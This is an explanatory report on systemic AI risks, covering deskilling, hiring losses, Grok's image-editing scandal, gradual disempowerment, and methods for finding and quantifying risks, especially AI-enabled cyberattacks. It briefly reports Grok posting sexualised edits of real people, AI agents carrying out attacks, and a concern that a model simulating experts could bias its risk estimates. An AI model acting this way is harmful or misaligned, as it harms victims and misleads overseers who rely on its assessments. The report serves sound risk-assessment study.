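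Even a shift in opinion of 0.034 standard deviations could decide a close vote. If opinion follows a bell curve and divides evenly, a shift of that size moves about 1.4% of people across the middle, turning a 50–50 split into 51.4–48.6. This would require every voter to use a chatbot that pushed in the same direction, whereas the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each user believed. The developer of a dominant model would be best placed to cause such a shift.

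### Loss of skill and judgement

People lose skills they stop practising, and they may never learn a skill if a tool always does the work. Grey and Segerie use the term "enfeeblement" for dependence on AI in mental tasks that people used to do themselves.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints raised practice grades even more and did no measurable harm in the exam, so the damage depends on how people use the tool.

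In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern among adults. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one, and they were not significantly faster at the task. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

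Both experiments concern beginners failing to learn a skill. Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. But the study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or the workload could also explain the drop.

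Losing a skill can be harmful when people still need it to check the tool that replaced it. Few people miss doing long division by hand, because calculators are cheap and reliable. But AI models still make mistakes, and someone who cannot do a task without AI will struggle to notice when the AI does it badly. If many organisations rely on similar models, fewer people will be able to catch the errors those models share. No study has yet followed a whole profession for long enough to show this happening.

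### Displacement of work

When AI takes over part of a job, an employer may keep its current staff and hire fewer new people. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that the United States was 1.5 million white-collar jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired, and names AI as a possible cause.

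The gap between actual employment and the level projected from earlier growth cannot by itself establish the cause, and its size depends on the trend line chosen. Steep interest rate rises in 2022 and 2023 and heavy hiring by many technology firms during the pandemic could also explain some of it. The decline also began only about five months after ChatGPT launched, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it.

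More detailed data strengthen the case that AI has reduced employment for one group, young workers in exposed occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records for millions of American workers and found that, from late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to those in less exposed occupations. The calculation accounts for anything that affects all of a firm's jobs equally, such as a fall in sales. It cannot rule out other causes that affect these young workers in particular, such as firms having hired too many junior programmers in 2021.

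*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) compared American firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not. Junior employment fell at the adopters, mainly because they hired more slowly. This fits the pattern in the Burning Glass report. However, early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring.

In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of AI on pay or hours. Their study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 1%. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks, and an average across all ages could hide losses among beginners.

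AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has shown how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs it explains. Even a modest decline in junior hiring could cause trouble later. Each firm saves money if AI does its trainees' work, but if most firms do this, they will all have fewer experienced people to hire in ten years.

### Grok's image editing on X

Flattery and slower hiring build up over months or years, but harm from a model on a large platform can build up within days. In late December 2025, X let its users use Grok, a model developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit any picture posted on the platform. Users asked Grok to put women into bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results as public replies, where the women's followers could see them.

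The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From this it estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear. The group did not check whether the people had consented or whether the original pictures were already revealing, so the number of victims is unknown.

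On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, and the British government called this insulting to victims. Within a week, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia had by then temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

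A tester could have discovered beforehand that Grok would undress people in photographs. The number of images was harder to foresee, because it depended on how easy the feature was to use and on users copying requests they saw others make.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that changes in work, culture and politics could combine until people had lost influence over their own institutions. Nobody would need to seize power, and no AI system would need to rebel. The argument has five steps:

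1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote, buy and protest, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI could eventually do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply. Firms and states that refused to use it would fall behind their competitors.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
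4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies with few workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and culture produced by AI could make the change seem normal.
5. In the end, people would have too little influence left to reverse the process.

States that live on oil revenue are a rough analogy for the third step. A government that does not depend on its citizens' taxes can more easily ignore their demands. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

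One objection is that many people have influence without doing paid work. Pensioners vote, and governments compete for their support. If laws and moral convictions protect people the economy does not need, the third step is weaker than it looks. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers who share many of their interests and expect to retire one day. No society has yet had to protect a whole population whose work it did not need.

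Critics can also argue that AI would strengthen people's influence if it reliably did what they wanted. Citizens could use AI to monitor officials, compare policies or manage their shares in companies. This would help most if ownership and access were widely spread. Even then, AI that did what each user wanted might not prevent a bad collective result, because every firm's AI could correctly advise it to replace its staff.

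*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) questions the second step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades because organisations change slowly, which would leave time to adapt. They also expect much human work to shift towards supervising AI, which would keep people necessary. Their argument assumes that people keep the skills to supervise, which the experiments with students and software developers give some reason to doubt.

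The evidence so far covers only small parts of the argument. A fall in junior hiring is consistent with gradual disempowerment, but also with the pattern of earlier waves of automation, after which people kept their political rights and found other work. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate the probability of disempowerment. They call for ways to measure human influence over institutions, since a society without such measures could not easily tell how far the process had gone.

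## How are systemic risks found before an AI system is released?

Before release, analysts have no users to follow over weeks or months, so they have to work out how a system could do harm. They can consult lists of known risks, map how people and machines control one another, write out chains of events, or ask experts. An invented example shows what each method reveals. A government plans to give all its secondary schools an AI tutor, built on a general-purpose model, that will help a million pupils with homework in every subject. The ministry and the schools are the deployers, and pupils and teachers are the users. Employers who later hire those pupils are among the people affected.

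### Catalogues of risks and incidents

The quickest way to start is with an existing list of risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository combines the risks named in many published frameworks. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, bringing the total to more than 1,700 categories. Combining sources matters because even the most thorough framework lacked about 30% of the risks found across all of them when researchers compiled the first version, as MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported. Many entries overlap, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the total overstates the number of separate risks.

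Specialised lists would give the ministry more detail. *SafeTutors* (2026) covers pupils' excessive trust in a tutor, their dependence on it, and "misrepresentation of understanding", in which ready-made answers let a pupil look competent without reasoning. *Astra* (2026) includes tutors that repeat pupils' false beliefs about history. *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* (2025) cites a review that found six areas of risk in schools, including the changing role of the teacher.

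The ministry would learn from these lists that dependence is possible, but not whether this tutor would cause it in these schools. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that lists of harms do not show how a harm applies to a particular system, how likely it is, or how to look for it.

Some evidence of risk comes from incidents that have already happened. The AI Incident Database collects reports of these from the public and from experts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the reports into ten types of harm and scores their severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It uses language models because there are too many reports for people to classify carefully, but *Time* noted that the researchers had not yet fully validated the method. Reporting is voluntary, which biases the sample. *Lessons for Editors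 of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

The main weakness of incident reporting for finding systemic risks is that people report specific events. Someone will probably report a school's AI tutor if it shows a child a violent image. But when pupils across a country slowly become worse at writing an argument, there may be no specific incident or victim to report.

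### Hazards in the whole system of people and machines

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangers that arise between the parts of a system. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and a colleague developed it from the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works, because safety depends on how people, software and organisations control one another. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to AI and tried it on three systems: an alarm for sepsis in premature babies, automatic insulin dosing, and an image generator for video storyboards. For the school tutor, the four steps might go as follows:

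1. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them, and decides which people and machines to include. One loss is that pupils leave school unable to do mathematics without help. A hazard is that a class moves on before it has understood a topic.
2. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls whom and what feedback each controller receives. Teachers decide when to start a new topic, and they judge from homework whether the class is ready.
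3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are decisions that cause danger when someone makes them, fails to make them, or makes them at the wrong time. Here, the teacher starts the next topic too early.
4. The analyst works out why this could happen. The tutor helped with the homework, so good marks no longer show that pupils understand the topic.

A test of the tutor alone would not reveal this hazard, because all its explanations could be correct. Rismani and colleagues found the same problem with the sepsis alarm. An audit could find its accuracy acceptable, but a baby could die because a doctor trusted the alarm too much or misread it. They also found that an AI system's role can change with the rules around it. An alarm gives advice if doctors may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it.

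The ministry can also use the diagram to judge evidence from trials. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), an AI model drafted messages to pupils in five British secondary schools, while expert human tutors supervised it and took responsibility for every message. If a government gave the same model to a million pupils without those tutors, it would remove a controller from the system, and the trial would be weak evidence that the new arrangement was safe.

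STPA describes relationships in terms of control and feedback, so it is less suited to looser influences, such as pupils persuading one another that learning to write is pointless. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. A diagram of a single school would not show what happens when all schools rely on the same tutor. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

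### Building scenarios

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines scenario building as setting out the causal steps that link a hazard to a harm. Engineers often do this with two kinds of diagram, both used in a large American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975.

An event tree starts with a triggering event and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Suppose an update to the model makes the tutor explain percentages wrongly. The developer's tests may catch the error. If the tests miss it, teachers may notice it, and their reports may or may not reach someone who can correct it. On the worst branch, a million pupils learn the same mistake before a national exam.

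A fault tree starts with a harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For example, employers could no longer trust school grades if pupils received marks for work the tutor did and no supervised exam counted enough to expose the difference. Because both conditions are necessary, the ministry could block this path by giving supervised exams enough weight.

Khlaaf considers fault trees unsuitable for AI. Engineers designed them for hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random, at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design. This objection is serious when a tree treats parts of a model like hardware components. It matters less when the branches are events in schools, such as a teacher missing an error. But because software failures come from the design, a flaw in the tutor will tend to appear in every school at once.

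Touzet and colleagues find that published AI scenarios usually deal with one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and rarely cover every step from hazard to harm. They also argue that scenarios are of limited use for decisions without estimates of likelihood and severity, since a ministry with 30 plausible scenarios cannot guard against all equally. Scenarios also have to start from a trigger or harm that someone has already thought of.

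### Asking experts

Experts can add to the list of possible risks, especially where there are few reports of past harm. In more structured methods, such as the Delphi technique, they first give their judgements separately, then see one another's reasons and revise their answers. This reduces the influence of whoever speaks first or most confidently.

A looser form of expert assessment covers AI's effects on the environment. Only one incident in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker scores above negligible for direct environmental damage, yet Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) cite that figure in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment published by the German Informatics Society. They are mainly concerned with damage that comes from the way AI changes other activities, and they describe it on three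 levels:

- Structural conditions make the damage more likely. They include concentrated power, weak governance, commercial pressure and the opacity of AI systems.
- Amplifying mechanisms spread it. One is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. Another is path dependence, in which early choices make it hard to change course later.
- Impacts are the harms that result, such as depleted resources, pollution and the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge.

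In the school example, a rebound effect could occur if a new version of the tutor used half as much electricity per answer but pupils asked three times as many questions. Total consumption would rise by half. Path dependence could follow if schools stopped buying textbooks and teachers planned all their lessons around the tutor, because it would then be hard for the country to switch to something better. If the tutor knew little about a region's history or language, schools there might gradually teach less of it. A tester who checked the tutor's answers one by one would probably miss all three risks.

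The assessment makes these mechanisms plausible but does not establish how large their effects are. Schön and colleagues reviewed existing literature and interviewed six experts, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. They used the interviews to illustrate the framework rather than test it, and did not ask the experts to rate the risks or settle disagreements. One author selected the literature and coded the interviews, so another team might have produced a different list of risks.

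### Searching by the system's characteristics

Consulting experts and catalogues tends to turn up familiar dangers. To counter this, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors work through the AI system's characteristics, which the paper divides into four categories, and ask what harm each characteristic could cause.

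| Category | What it covers | A question about the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | What if it holds pupils' attention better than any teacher? |
| Domain knowledge | The subjects it has expertise in | How could it use a detailed knowledge of teenage psychology? |
| Affordances | The access, tools and surroundings that let it act | What if it can message pupils at home? |
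| Impact domains | The areas of life where harm occurs | What could happen to the teaching profession? |

Assessors imagine one characteristic of the system at a time at its highest plausible level and hold the others constant. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. For example, if an AI tutor became extremely good at holding attention, pupils might start to prefer it to their classmates. Assessors then consider pairs of characteristics. Knowledge of psychology and permission to message pupils at home may each be harmless, but together they would let the tutor influence children when no teacher is present.

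Assessors also distinguish harms caused by a system's incompetence, such as teaching a false date, from harms caused by what it does well. A tutor that always produces a clear solution may leave pupils with no reason to attempt problems themselves, as in the Turkish experiment with an ordinary chatbot. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the greatest harms to come from competence, and standard accuracy tests are poorly suited to detecting those harms.

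Next, assessors trace paths forwards from what the system can do and backwards from possible harms. Working forwards, they might begin with the tutor's ability to mark essays. If it slightly favours one style of writing, teachers might coach pupils in that style to improve their marks, and in time most school leavers would write alike. Wisakanto and colleagues list ways in which harms spread, and three apply here: small effects accumulate, the same bias appears wherever schools use the same model, and people adapt their practices to the system. Working backwards, assessors might begin with a shortage of mathematics teachers in ten years' time and find a cause that no transcript of a pupil's conversation would reveal: schools may have cut junior posts because the tutor could do part of the work, leaving few experienced teachers to replace those who retire.

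Wisakanto and colleagues give up some detail for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The method takes considerable time and expertise, and the examples meant to help assessors may also limit what they imagine. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust, but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues, and later studies still need to measure how many hazards assessors find with it.

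### Assessing the society as well as the model

The same tutor could do little damage in one country and a great deal in another. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) therefore propose the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, which uses measurable indicators to describe the society that will receive an AI system. It has three parts, here with possible indicators for the tutor:

- Vulnerability means the background conditions that expose a society to harm, such as a shortage of qualified teachers or reliance on a single supplier.
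- Coping capacity means the resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it, such as textbooks in the cupboard and teachers who can take over a lesson.
- Adaptive capacity means longer-term measures to reduce the risk, such as teacher training, exams without AI, and contracts that let schools change supplier.

Suppose two countries buy the tutor and it stops working for a week. In the first, every class has a qualified teacher, so lessons continue with some inconvenience. In the second, a third of mathematics classes have no qualified teacher and depend on the tutor, so they lose a week of teaching. Tests of the model would have given the same results in both countries.

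Gandhi and colleagues built their prototype to assess resilience to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons, and they suggest it could also cover over-reliance on AI and loss of skills. When they tested it on Australia, they found specific weaknesses in areas including medical stockpiles and cybersecurity staffing. But they could not say whether the country was resilient enough overall, because they had no agreed standard and no scores for other countries. A ministry would face the same difficulty, since nobody knows what proportion of qualified teachers is enough to make the tutor safe.

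### Failures that nobody can list

All the methods for finding hazards require someone to name a danger in advance. Jackson and colleagues point out that this works for a reactor, because engineers can largely specify its possible failures, but not for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting. A pupil can ask the tutor about fractions, a diet or a quarrel at home. Society's reactions add further possibilities, and no team could list them all.

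Khlaaf agrees that the number of uses makes the risks of general-purpose models intractable, and proposes narrowing the uses. Makers of self-driving cars define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car should work properly, such as motorways in dry weather. For the tutor, the domain could be the national curriculum, pupils aged 11 to 16, and no medical or personal advice. Analysts would then study the hazards within those limits and how the tutor might go beyond them. A ministry can set such limits more easily than the developer of the underlying model, whose customers may use it for almost anything. But limits do not prevent slow harms, because pupils can lose the ability to work alone while using the tutor exactly as the ministry intended.

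Wisakanto and colleagues also accept that nobody can list every harm, and they defend their search as a way to sample widely enough to find the most serious ones. That is a good reason to search, but finding nothing isn't reassuring, because assessors cannot know how much they missed.

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, argue that society can build resilience without a complete list of possible failures. A school system with capable teachers, supervised exams and spare textbooks can withstand a faulty update or a supplier's bankruptcy, whether or not anyone predicted it. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that talk of resilience can shift responsibility to the people who have to adapt, which is partly why they apply their framework to companies. A firm that spreads its product widely makes society more vulnerable, but it can also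 give customers tools to detect failures and recover from them.

Resilience offers less protection against harms that weaken it. If teachers leave most explanations to the tutor for ten years, fewer of them will be able to take over when it fails. After release, the ministry would have to keep checking whether teachers can still teach without the tutor, even if no analyst had predicted how it would fail.

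## How do analysts estimate how large a risk is?

The ministry needs to know roughly how large each of the AI tutor's risks is to decide which to guard against first. Analysts estimate the size of a risk by assigning a probability and an amount of harm to the ways it could happen. The most detailed estimates for AI concern cyberattacks, because past attacks have left records and much of the damage can be measured in money. Even these estimates depend heavily on expert judgement.

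### Capability and risk

Developers usually measure what a model can do, and many of their safety policies call for more safeguards once its abilities pass a set level. But a score on a hacking test describes only the model, and the harm also depends on who uses it, whom they attack and how good the defences are. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. A model that finds rare software flaws may score higher than one that writes fluent scam emails, but the scam-writing model could do more damage if thousands of criminals can use it.

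Some aviation safety limits are defined directly in terms of harm. American rules require that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by one plane. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite this rule and argue for comparable estimates of AI risk, such as the probability that annual damage exceeds a set amount.

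### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, developed their method on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of realistic ones, mostly of kinds that have happened before.
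2. They build a risk model for each scenario. It contains the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They divide the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.
3. They set a baseline by estimating each factor for attackers who have no useful AI. The figures come from incident reports and other records, and an expert reviews them. As a test, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, who objected to all three.
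4. They choose indicators of what an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because these are cheap and repeatable. Experiments that compare people with and without AI are more informative, but they cost more and soon go out of date.
5. They estimate uplift, the increase in attackers' ability to cause harm that comes from using AI. Experts consider how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.
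6. They combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from one expert's range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The result is a spread of possible harms, with the more plausible ones occurring more often.

In the second step, analysts have to compromise on how finely they divide an attack into stages. Finer division gives experts narrower questions, which are easier to answer, and shows which stage is hardest for criminals. But it also makes analysts more likely to leave out a route that an attacker could take.

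### Calculating expected harm

The four factors give a simple formula:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success.

Here is an invented example. Without AI, 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. Expected annual harm is

100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million.

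With AI, there are 120 groups, each attempts 15 attacks, and 3% succeed:

120 × 15 × 0.03 × $500,000 = $27 million.

The uplift is $17 million a year. No factor has risen by more than 50%, but the increases multiply, so expected harm is 2.7 times as high. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would have estimated that it was 1.5 times as high.

This calculation treats the factors as independent, and the answer changes if they are not. Suppose the experts cannot tell how useful AI will be to criminals. They think that 60 or 180 groups are equally likely, and so are success rates of 1% and 5%. The averages are still 120 groups and 3%, and if the two factors are independent, expected harm is still $27 million. But a high success rate may attract more criminals. If 180 groups always go with a 5% success rate, and 60 groups with 1%, the two possible outcomes are

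180 × 15 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $67.5 million

60 × 15 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $4.5 million,

and their average is $36 million, a third more than before. The link could also run the other way. If AI mainly draws in beginners who usually fail, 180 groups might go with a 1% success rate and 60 groups with 5%, and expected harm would be only $18 million. Murray and colleagues left out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success to keep the calculation manageable, although they think better odds could attract more attackers.

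The experts estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack on the assumption that the attacker has completed the stage before, because an attacker skilled enough to complete the first stage will probably do better than average at the others. Suppose an attack has three stages, and each succeeds 30% of the time. If the stages were independent, the whole attack would succeed 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. But if attackers who complete the first stage have a 60% chance at the second, and those who complete the second have an 80% chance at the third, the attack succeeds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 14.4% of the time, more than five times as often.

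Averages can also hide rare disasters. If 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost $100,000 and the other costs $40.1 million, the average is $500,000, but no attack costs close to that. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range around the average. This probably makes their totals too low when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such extremes separately.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

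*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs (sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money) to espionage by the most capable states. The indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them.

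The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study. They assessed only one of the nine models, in which criminals steal and lock a small firm's data and demand a ransom. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, even this one model required up to 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight, the team simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five different cybersecurity specialists and having it answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

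In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. The increase was greatest for amateur phishing, where AI can help write personal messages and gather information about victims. The increase came mainly from more attacks in some scenarios, and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall probably comes from the experts' uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower than the baseline ranges and left less room for extreme values. This lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

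The models may overstate the harm in each scenario because they are built on the assumption that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods. However, the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help compare options, such as which defences to strengthen first.

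The numbers are also out of date. The team ran its last simulations in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Criminal use was already changing quickly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations within a month, while still directing much of the work. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. The leading models of late 2026 are much better at hacking than those of 2025. The team also estimated the harm from an AI model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks, and those higher figures may now be the better guide.

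### Simulated experts

Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply in the formula, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the human experts were right, the other eight models may understate the risk considerably.

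The human answers had faults too. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less harm from a more capable model than from a weaker one, which makes little sense if the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used language models as simulated experts and tested them on questions with known answers. The models had to predict an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark from the results of other agents. For two leading models of 2025, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. This is good evidence that language models can estimate test results, but weaker evidence that they can estimate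 how many criminals there are or how often they succeed, because no benchmark measures those things.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study. They traced one persistent gap between the estimates to an ambiguous question, and got consistent answers after rewording it. Researchers using simulated experts can make such a correction within hours, while reconvening a human panel could take months.

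A panel of simulated experts may nevertheless give a false impression of agreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares how language models and 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question about the probability of an existential catastrophe. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. Nobody knows the right answer, so the models' narrow range may reflect similar training. Five simulated experts with different job descriptions but the same underlying model can share errors that averaging their answers does little to remove.

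### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds*, Jackson and colleagues ask how likely it is that AI-enabled attacks have passed a level that society considers intolerable. They propose to estimate this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others. Each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. When analysts get new evidence about one variable, software updates the probabilities of the others. Murray and colleagues use such networks mainly to combine the stages of a single attack, while Jackson and colleagues want to include wider conditions, such as criminals' access to AI and the strength of defences.

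An invented network with two variables shows how the updating works. Analysts think there is a 40% chance that criminals have easy access to an AI model that writes excellent phishing messages. If they do, the chance of a sharp rise in losses is 70%; if they don't, it is 20%. Overall, the chance of a sharp rise is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%.

If investigators then find such a model for sale on a criminal forum, the chance of a sharp rise goes up to 70%. The network also works in reverse. If losses rise sharply before anyone has found the model, the chance that criminals have one increases from 40% to

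(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ 0.4 = 70%.

A real network would have many more variables and could combine test results, crime statistics and expert opinion. For phishing, Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated AI system got 54% of its targets to click on a link. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%. They also report that recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but this count does not show how many involved AI. They present the network as a way to develop a threshold and do not propose a definitive one.

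The method has several limits. Data on AI-enabled crime are scarce, and some come from security firms that profit when a threat looks serious. Analysts have to review the network's structure as well as its numbers, because criminals change their methods. Large networks also need many estimates, as Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and a variable with ten such causes needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, so it cannot directly represent defenders and attackers who keep reacting to each other.

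### Disputes over validation

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a 2026 workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Their hardest problem was how to tell whether an estimate is any good. An insurer can compare a model of flood damage with records of past floods, but the catastrophic attacks that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The participants did not agree on what evidence would justify relying on a model.

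Analysts can partly check an estimate by changing one input at a time and seeing whether the conclusion changes. In the invented ransomware example, a success rate of 1% instead of 3% would reduce expected harm with AI from $27 million to $9 million, which is less than the baseline, so the claim that AI increases risk depends on that one number. Researchers can also test part of a model by giving novice hackers access to AI and measuring how much better they do. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing their networks by entering only what analysts knew before a real incident and seeing whether the model would have predicted it. Each of these checks can expose a bad estimate, but a model could pass all of them and still be very inaccurate.

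Participants also disagreed about how detailed models should be. AI systems that are good at one stage of an attack tend to be good at others, so the factors are linked. The number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five factors to 45 with ten. Some participants doubted that the available data could support that much detail. A complicated model may look more precise than a simple one even though more of its numbers are guesses.

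There was more agreement that the field should use several models, as weather forecasters do. Even if two models give different estimates of the damage, both may show that one defence prevents more of it than another, and a government can act on that ranking. However, if both models rely on the same benchmark or the same simulated experts, their agreement is weaker evidence.

The workshop's most important point for release decisions is that analysts can model only some of the possible attacks, so many totals are best read as lower limits. A lower limit can show that a risk is already large, but it cannot show that a risk is small, which is what a developer needs to show before releasing a model.

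Using an AI model to simulate experts raises another difficulty, because the model would be helping to estimate the risk from AI. Participants worried that a more capable model might recognise how its answers would be used and bias them. They still wanted more research on the method, because few people know enough about both AI and the relevant type of attack.

### Diffuse social harms

The workshop did not cover job losses or bias, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for either. Their formula requires an actor, an attempt and a success, and none of these exists when a pupil gradually comes to rely on an AI tutor to solve problems.

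Parts of the method could still be useful. Suppose, as another invented example, that a million pupils have the tutor, 20% of them let it do their homework, and one in ten of those fails a final exam that they would otherwise have passed. The expected harm is

1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20,000 additional failures.

The ministry could measure the baseline directly by introducing the tutor in randomly chosen schools first and comparing their results with those of the other schools. Its estimate would then depend less on expert opinion than the cyber models do. But the calculation adds up only the harm to individual pupils, so it leaves out collective harms, such as employers' loss of trust in school grades, which develop through people's reactions over many years.

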